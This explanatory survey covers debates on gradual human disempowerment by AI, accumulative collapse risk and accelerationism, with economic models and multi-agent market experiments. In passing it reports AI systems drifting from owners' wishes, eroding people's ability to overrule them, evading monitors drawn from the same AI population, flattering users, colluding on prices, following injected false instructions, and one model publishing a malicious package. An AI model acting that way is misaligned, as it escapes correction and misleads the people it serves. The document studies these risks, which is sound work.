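Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations, but no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners, which does not fit well with an explanation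 centred on office careers. Standard statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, so they may overstate the losses.

Even perfect employment figures would measure influence only indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws.

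Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure disempowerment in individual conversations. Two of them worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

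Researchers used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that one of these things could happen. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or their health. Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romance and tell them when to send it, and some who had sent such messages later said the words weren't theirs.

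These rates mostly describe potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the kind of users who do so may have changed. The study provides little evidence about institutions, and a person could make every decision in her own life wisely and still have no influence over her employer or government.

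Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people using AI win by letting it make judgements they wouldn't have made themselves, important work could stop reflecting human values even while humans nominally do it. Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models to please users might make the problem worse.

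## Whether aligned AI systems would prevent disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. If that is right, solving alignment would not by itself solve structural risk. If it is wrong, competition is dangerous mainly because it pushes companies and states to use AI they can't trust, and better alignment would remove most of the danger.

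The dispute is mostly about single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants. Critch and Kulveit think this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Tom Davidson think it would prevent most of the harm, or at least leave some people in control.

### Where an aligned firm would go wrong

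When Critch published the Production Web story in 2021, Christiano asked him at what point a firm aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against them. Christiano argued that such a firm would automate as fully as its rivals, but for its shareholders' benefit. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to build factories, and would tell the board what was going wrong. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story were simply misaligned.

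Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to stop holding them, even though it warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping these meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch also warned against treating 0.9999 as if it were 1. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board wanted, and the losses compounded without anyone noticing and correcting them, 10,000 decisions would preserve only 37%.

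Christiano answered that an AI system that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. The two therefore disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch calls the AI chief executive well aligned because it obeyed the order to speed up, while Christiano calls it misaligned because the shareholders end up dead.

They also disagree about how strong the competition is. Christiano estimated that someone who invested 95% of her income while everyone else invested 99% would keep about half her original share of the world's wealth after the economy grew 10,000-fold. With continuous compounding, she would keep about 69%. On those figures, people could spend a good deal on themselves without falling far behind.

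### Advisers and owners

Greenblatt argues, against *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people with aligned AI advisers would not give their power away. He expects them to ask AI systems how different ways of running a company or a country would turn out. A director who learned that a plan would leave him powerless would reject it for selfish reasons, without coordinating with anyone. Shareholders and voters could do the same. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, the courts and the rest of the economy could contain them. Greenblatt does expect some people to gain power by deceiving others about what AI is doing. But he doubts that the most powerful people would let their own organisations mislead them before they thought to ask for advice.

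Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion by considering who would own assets. Most people might lose their wages, but some would still own land, factories and data centres, and aligned AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would therefore pay for most culture and keep some influence over it. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies would lose power when a truthful AI adviser could warn them.

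Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small number of people with most of the power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those outcomes had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance, which would still justify a lot of work. He describes his notes as very rough.

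By contrast, Critch guessed in 2021 that there was at least a 10% chance of competing cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He gave a takeover by a single AI system at most about a 3% chance. His guesses are not strictly comparable with those above, because he did not assume that researchers had solved alignment.

### Leaders who serve institutions

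Kulveit replied that powerful people have less control than Greenblatt assumes. A chief executive has aims of her own, but she also has to keep the company growing and gets money and status for doing so. Kulveit expects a company's AI systems to serve the company in much the same way, rather than any particular person in it.

Suppose a president asks a government AI system whether he is losing power. The system might truthfully say that he is, and that only a massive reform of the government would help. It might then refuse to assist with the reform because destabilising the government is illegal. The system would be honest and law-abiding, but the president would be no better off. If it served him personally instead, the country would have moved towards dictatorship.

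Kulveit's historical example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a real say in what their customs officers collected and could spend the money, whereas today's king has almost no say in either. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. One reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament. The example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that rulers fail to notice the loss.

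Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers giving every citizen a personal AI adviser. Companies and states would have advisers too, running on far more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers because both sides rely on human intelligence, but a cheap AI system might have little chance against the company's expensive one. The company's systems could also share information and act together, while citizens' systems would pursue many different aims. Kulveit thinks personal advisers would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering them. His research group tried to test how AI systems of different abilities bargain with one another, but had to stop almost all of this work for lack of money.

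Leaders also have to act on the advice they get. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades but have done much less than the scientists recommended. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks leaders would take the threat of imminent death more seriously. He expects them to behave more as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have so far avoided using on one another. That is a good reason to expect action against a sudden disaster, but a weaker reason to expect it against a slow decline in which the leaders themselves stay rich and safe.

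### Krueger's two teams

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that asking for advice would be too slow. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that gives people days to think will lose to one that doesn't.

Krueger imagines two teams, each made up of people and AI. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people say the same, but add that they must remain in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. He expects team A to win and its people to lose control, even though both AI systems followed their instructions.

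Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive. In a gentler version with many teams, the ones that delegate everything spread gradually, like the automated firms in the Production Web. If they start with 1% of all power and their odds of 1 to 99 grow by a fraction *g* every quarter, they reach half after

*t* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*) quarters.

| Growth in the odds each quarter | Quarters to reach half | Years |
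|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 1,149 |
| 1% | 462 | 115 |
| 5% | 94 | 24 |
| 20% | 25 | 6 |

Greenblatt expects an aligned AI system's rivals to have only a very small advantage over it, because it doesn't need to consult anybody from day to day. It can compete as hard as they do and let people decide later how to use the proceeds. It has to keep those people alive in the meantime, but feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world GDP. Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost far more, though that share would shrink as the economy grew.

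Greenblatt also works through a case in which alignment is still difficult. Company B wants people to stay in control and company A doesn't care. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety, which leaves it ahead a third of the time. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B wins with people in control one time in six, compared with one in two if alignment had required no extra work.

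That is a large loss, but Greenblatt thinks B might incur it only once, which would change the starting odds but not the growth rate. Krueger expects companies to face the same choice repeatedly. For example, an AI system might offer to build a successor that would win the market but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. If a company accepted ten such offers, the chance that all ten successors were aligned would be about 35%.

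The calculation doesn't show who owns the winners' gains. Companies run entirely by AI could hold half of all power and still pay their profits to human shareholders, and Greenblatt thinks what matters is who gets to spend them. The calculation also leaves out rules that could cancel the winners' advantage. If the delegators' odds grow by 5% a quarter, a quarterly levy of about 4.8% on their resources would stop the growth. If the odds grow by 20%, the levy would need to be about 17%. Governments might be reluctant to impose it on their own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that don't put power first tend to lose influence to those that do, which may create a risk of catastrophe even if AI is aligned.

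*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 draft, assumes that researchers have found a way to build powerful AI that lets people shut it down. Even then, an organisation that used its off switch might lose to one that never did, so each would want the others to use theirs first. Davidson is more optimistic because the same few leaders would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish cheating. Punishment works only if the cheated side is still strong enough to retaliate, which again depends on how quickly an advantage grows.

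### Who would own the capital

Davidson's argument about ownership relies on property rights. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database and has value only while a state can and will enforce it. Davidson had asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that wages limit the damage today, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

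Secure property would not help people who own very little. Duvenaud noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Anthropic's planned share offering would let them invest in one of these companies, although the new shareholders could not outvote the founders.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models who ends up owning Britain's capital. People own everything in the simulation, but most of the owners may not be British. A foreign AI company charges much more than its services cost to provide and sends the difference, about 13% of national output, to its parent abroad. If the government taxes only robots, the foreign owner still accumulates most of the country's capital. A 10% levy on digital AI services limits foreign ownership to about half, and the most effective policy tested, a withholding tax with a rebate, limits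 it to about 40%.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing the income from AI by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for politicians. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves. At the extreme, each citizen could have a switch that shuts down particular machines, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho offer the switches mainly to illustrate the principle, since giving millions of people a way to destroy important equipment has obvious drawbacks.

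They also think it is too fatalistic to assume that governments will abandon people whose work has no value. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute. This is encouraging, but the workers who fund pensions expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owners of automated companies would never expect to need a basic income. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud was much gloomier. He thinks many citizens would become full-time activists competing for larger payments, and that people might come to see supporting a "legacy human" as irresponsible if the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

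### Power concentration without a plot

A few people could end up with most of the power without anyone planning a coup. The owners of automated companies could let the market run while everyone else lost influence, as in the intelligence curse. Davidson finds this much more convincing than a scenario in which the owners lose power too. He still worries more about AI-enabled coups, because he expects them to concentrate power further.

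*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to explain why some people might keep their influence much longer than others. A group has leverage if AI needs something that only that group can supply. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls a bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, can stay better off than it was before AI until AI hardly needs anyone. If AI remains a tool, people bargain with whoever controls it, and everyone else's position depends on how much the controllers care about them.

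Aligned AI could therefore keep humanity as a whole in control while leaving nearly everyone powerless. This powerlessness is structural under the one-agent test, because if one owner gave her shares away, the other owners would go on automating and most people's position would hardly change.

### Whether AI would stay aligned

Mohseni's model also supports part of the case for alignment. An AI system that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it could produce 90% as much without them, they could get no more than 10% of the output. Once AI needs nothing from people and they can no longer do it much harm, only its concern for them keeps them as well off as they were before.

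But a system that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. In the model, aligned systems avoid being outgrown only if the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share they leave to people. If that share is 10% and a misaligned system loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch it at least 20% of the time. If the monitors come from the same AI population, misaligned monitors will miss more cases. Suppose the monitors would catch 40% of cases if all of them were aligned. Misaligned systems then take over once they make up more than half the population.

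*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, alignment survives if AI systems depend on people to restore them after failures and people favour the aligned ones. As AI systems become more self-sufficient, the aligned ones lose this advantage. Harsher penalties may not help, because if evaluators make mistakes, very severe penalties can favour systems that only look compliant.

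Davidson expects alignment to improve with each generation of AI systems, at least if the first are reasonably well aligned, because companies could set millions of them to work on aligning their successors. Mohseni instead assumes that the systems that keep the most resources spread fastest, but this need not happen if developers decide which systems to copy. Developers' commercial choices do not reliably favour safety, however. Anthropic released the more usable but riskier version of Mythos 5, although its later models did better in tests.

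### Whether handing over decisions would be a loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* generally treats handing decisions to AI as bad. Davidson thinks it could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI system might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, hasn't obviously lost anything.

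*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on competition. Even an AI system that has to protect people's welfare could treat the possibility of being overruled as a problem and reduce it by making people less able to overrule the system. People would keep their formal authority but lose the ability to use it. The paper compares this to the mild, caring government described by Alexis de Tocqueville, which keeps its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

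A defender of handing over control to AI could say that such a system isn't really aligned, because people value being able to correct it. Mohseni reaches the compatible result that, if people do value this, AI makes them better off than before only if it cares enough to accept correction. But some people may care only about how well their lives go, and no experiment can show that they are wrong.

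### Davidson's strongest version of the threat

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapting their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they spend some resources on worthless projects of their own, and anyone who uses them gains an advantage. People come to accept this because they believe, for example, that the AI's projects matter too, or that nobody needs to worry about what happens in 20 years. Careful people have to use the same systems to keep up. Eventually more than 99% of what the systems produce goes to their own projects. Since nobody is about to die, leaders have little selfish reason to stop it.

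He then supposes that researchers have solved alignment. In this scenario, companies could sell truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery and governments prefer advice that justifies what they are already doing. Companies might avoid using truthful AI themselves because it would make them look bad. Nobody would then have the honest adviser that Greenblatt's argument depends on. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated the worrying conversations higher than average, which is slight evidence that the market could work this way.

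Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't think it is a large threat, because AI would have to be accurate wherever customers could check it, and that honesty might carry over to other questions. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth. In Krueger's version, which requires no deception, a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. The more people took such deals, the harder it would be for others to refuse.

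### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. Researchers could measure how quickly the gap grows between similar companies that do and don't require human approval for important decisions. Developers could report whether the extra cost of aligning each new model is shrinking, which would help show whether Greenblatt or Krueger is right about whether that cost is one-time. Bargaining experiments like those Kulveit's group tried could measure how badly a cheap adviser does against an expensive one. Ownership records could show whether ordinary people's share of AI capital is rising or falling. It would be harder to learn in advance whether leaders would act on unwelcome advice about their own power.

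Other disagreements would remain even with all of this evidence. People would still have to decide how much drift makes an AI system misaligned, whether a world run by a few rich people counts as disempowerment, and whether it matters who makes decisions if the decisions are good.

They also disagree about how long society can wait for the evidence. Davidson thinks much of this work can be left until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and use AI to respond. Mohseni argues that people should seek binding commitments while AI still depends on humans, because a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Trammell and Ho make a milder version of the same point. They expect technology to create new ways of sharing control over machines, but warn that the range of politically feasible options may begin to shrink.

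## How small harms and connected systems could add up to collapse

People could lose their influence while the economy and the state kept working, but AI might also make those systems break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs for a goal nobody intended. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

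Researchers already study most of these smaller harms, such as disinformation and surveillance, as ethical or social problems. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate them from existential risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies her term "accumulative" to milder harms that build up through everyday use of AI, and treats existential threats as a separate subject.

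### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. In this scenario, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers can take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

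Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh describes four stages in such a crisis. A disturbance, such as a software bug, first affects one system, then spreads to others through their connections. Its effects grow because one system builds on another's errors or the disturbance returns to where it began. If the effects cross a threshold, the whole network changes abruptly.

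A system can cross a threshold for collapse without any visible change. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally and can carry 100 units each. If each carries 80, two lines can fail and the other eight can still carry the load, at 100 each. If demand grows until each line carries 91, nothing looks different on an ordinary day, but when one line fails, the other nine have to carry about 101 each, so they fail too.

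In Kasirzadeh's scenario, stopping the person who launches the cyberattack would prevent that blackout, but a storm could bring down the overloaded lines just as easily. Under the one-agent test, removing the attacker would hardly change the risk, while restoring the spare capacity would greatly reduce it.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and made it worse by reducing the flow of emergency water.

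Perrow thought such accidents were likely in systems that met two conditions. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means that events follow one another so quickly, with so little slack, that people cannot stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since most problems there can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant meets both conditions. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often.

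Many AI deployments are becoming more complex in this sense. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) compare three settings. A company that runs every AI agent in its claims department can inspect or stop them all. If its agents trade with other companies' agents in a shared marketplace, it controls only its own. On the open internet there is no central authority, and interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

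Coupling varies much more. A programmer who reviews AI-written code before anyone uses it has plenty of time to catch a mistake. PyPI also had time to remove the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, although some outside machines had already installed it. Electricity grids and financial markets allow less time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents on a smart grid might all follow one another or settle on high prices without any agreement, though these are scenarios, not experimental results.

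Coupling is also partly a choice. The grid operators in the opening example gave up their slack because it cost money.

Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, have backups for important equipment and can halt an operation that looks wrong. Their record is a good reason to doubt that accidents in such systems are inevitable. It is less reassuring about AI agents from different companies that have not worked or trained together.

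### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4% because of worries about European debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the summary by staff of two federal regulators reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

Shortly before, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth over $4 billion in total. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They didn't want to hold the contracts for long and soon began selling them, often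 to one another. This increased the volume, which made the original program sell more, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, the program would sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even if no buyer wanted to keep them.

Other firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved too fast. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers as prices were falling, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

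Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the futures regulator, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The exchange where the contracts traded objected even to the emphasis on the large sale, which it called legitimate. The sale made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though it is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash. So at least one person broke the market's rules, but most of the programs did what their owners had set them up to do.

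The crash fits Perrow's account well. It also ended quickly, because the market had a way to pause and nothing physical had broken.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents might fail together simply because they are similar. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They measured the part of each model's trading that did not respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If these leftover parts are independent, they cancel out in a large group. If they have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* traders is

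(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the part divided by *N* but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was about 0.021 and ρσ² about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models were more strongly correlated, whether or not the same company made them, so buying from several suppliers might help less than one would hope. But the seven models were mostly small, and the 21 pairs in the analysis shared models, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be.

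Ross and colleagues also simulated a market that mixed AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, a market of only AI traders had an average pricing error five to seven times as large as a market of only random traders. The comments also told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they followed bad instructions.

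Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, produced crashes in a simulated market without any false information. They asked three models how they would trade in 108 market situations and used the answers to program agents. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A large seller then sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without the agents, this sale lowered the price by only 2.6%.

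| Agents in the market | Runs in which the price fell at least 5% |
|---|---|
| 200 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32% |
| 300 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94% |
| 600 based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% |
| 800 based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% |

The DeepSeek agents sold everything once they were losing money, which pushed the price down further and led others to sell. Agents using a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not trade on price changes alone and had no effect. These percentages are uncertain because they are based on nine answers per situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the figure for 300 DeepSeek agents ranged from 40% to 100%, and the figure for 800 Gemini agents ranged from 0% to 100%.

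Switching all 300 DeepSeek agents to Luna would remove their effect, although removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A process that no one seems to lead may therefore depend heavily on whoever supplies or chooses the model. In a larger simulated crash, modelled on the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Simple safeguards outside the model (automatic trading halts and loss limits) removed that effect, much as the five-second pause had helped in the real crash.

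It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that in Federal Reserve experiments AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. None of the studies it covers recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

AI agents can also cause slower harm by keeping prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers set prices repeatedly. Two sellers instructed to value long-term profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them prioritised only immediate profit, and to 3% with five sellers that prioritised long-term profits. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome also depends on how companies set up their agents. Agents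 that received their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, while those that received summaries of their own profits and updated less often moved towards competitive prices. Such overcharging could make many people poorer, but that harm falls far short of collapse.

### Loss of control without a hostile agent

Safety engineers have a method for analysing failures in which every part works as intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and a technique based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI.

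On this view, safety depends on keeping a system within certain limits, and control is lost when the system leaves them. A controller, such as a person, a program or a regulator, gives instructions to a process, receives feedback about it, and has a model of it that may be wrong. Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part, and look for instructions that would be unsafe if missing, wrong, badly timed or left in force too long. Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe instruction.

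Applied to the flash crash, the method would identify the selling program as a controller with poor feedback. The program tracked trading volume but not price, and in effect treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That was false when the high-frequency traders were mostly trading among themselves. The program caused harm without malfunctioning or having a hostile goal. The remedy would be to give it better feedback or limit how fast it could sell.

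The method is less useful when nobody is responsible for the whole system. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement and left systems with many AI agents or no single controller to later work. They also set aside misalignment and said it is an open question whether their approach would work for AI at least as capable as people. For now, the method is easier to apply to one trading program or one power grid than to Kasirzadeh's scenario.

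### The survival stories exchange

Accumulative risk also complicates arguments about how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four "survival stories": AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban the research that would make it that powerful, powerful AI has goals compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of coming true after the previous ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be 6.25%.

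The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replied in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) that a technical limit on AI would not remove accumulative risk. Companies and governments could still connect weaker systems throughout the economy, the state and the military without suitable safeguards. In the example above, if such a limit left a 5% chance of collapse, the total risk would rise to 8.75%.

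Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh doubts that accidents would give enough warning of accumulative risk. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so regulators had little reason to tighten the rules until the whole system was fragile. She suggests testing how well society would withstand AI-related shocks, much as central banks now run stress tests.

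She also sees a problem for the precautionary principle, which, roughly, forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Deploying one more AI system adds very little risk, so the principle might permit each deployment on its own but forbid the whole series.

Cappelen and colleagues answered that their model already covers gradual disasters. It spans thousands of years, and if weak AI led to extinction over several centuries, they would not count that AI as too weak to destroy humanity. They also argued that an ideal precautionary rule would account for how each deployment makes later ones harder to avoid, and would require a ban once the total risk became too high. They agreed that this would be politically difficult, partly because countries would have to act together.

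This makes their model consistent, but it also makes the technical story harder to establish. Evidence that AI had stopped improving would no longer be enough, because someone would also have to show that people could safely keep using the existing systems. Vredenburgh's practical point therefore still holds despite the reply.

### Why recovery might fail

The accumulative hypothesis is weakest on whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without causing an irreversible loss for humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that disruption spreads than that it lasts. The same connections helped scientists share the virus's genome and develop vaccines within a year.

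*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the spread of a disaster, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover as separate steps, each needing its own evidence. People live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. An irreversible collapse could leave survivors, but it would have to destroy their ability to rebuild any viable civilisation.

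Several things could slow recovery. Engineers need communications to restart a power grid, and communications need electricity. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. If AI had run essential services for a generation, few people might know how to run them by hand. New shocks could also arrive faster than people could repair the damage. Suppose shocks reduce a country's capacity to run essential services by ten points every year, and repairs restore only seven. After ten years, its capacity would have fallen by 30 points.

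These are reasons to expect a slow recovery, not a permanent collapse. The country in the example could start to rebuild once the shocks stopped. The loss would be permanent only if the shocks continued indefinitely or people everywhere lost the knowledge or resources they needed to rebuild. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause that, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes wars and AI-assisted biological weapons. But then a decisive event would do much of the damage, and the accumulated harms would mainly explain why nobody prevented that event.

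Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to find her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and hopes computer simulations will test it further. She mentions a weaker version about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which is easier to defend because it does not require the collapse to be permanent. A collapse that lasted 20 years could kill hundreds of millions of people even if the survivors eventually rebuilt everything.

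## Accelerationism and the claim that no one can steer

Stress tests and spare capacity are useful only if people can still decide how they use AI. Accelerationists doubt that people can, or think they shouldn't try. They often treat three separate claims as one: nobody can steer the course of technology, nobody should, and the result will be good for people. None of these follows from the others. For example, farmers can't stop a flood that may ruin them, so being unable to steer something doesn't mean its result will be good.

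The best-known writers hold different combinations of these claims. Nick Land is a British philosopher who left academia in the late 1990s. Beff Jezos and bayeslord are the pseudonyms of two Twitter users who coined the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist, and Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares their enthusiasm for technology but not their objection to steering it.

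| | Can people steer technology? | Should they try? | Will the result be good for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | All they can do is cooperate with it | He doesn't judge it by that standard |
| Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Not accurately | No, they should speed it up | Good for intelligence, which may not stay human |
| Andreessen | They can at least slow it down | No, they should speed it up | Yes |
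| Mechanize's founders | They can change its speed but not its destination | No, they should speed it up | Yes |
| Buterin | Yes | Yes, towards defence | That depends on the direction they choose |

White supremacists who hope to start a race war through terrorism also call themselves accelerationists. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, explains that theirs is a different idea with the same name.

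### Land's runaway circuit

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts from two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback corrects any drift, as in Critch's control loops. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land thinks capitalism works by positive feedback, in which trade makes industry more profitable, industry gives traders more to sell, and each keeps enlarging the other.

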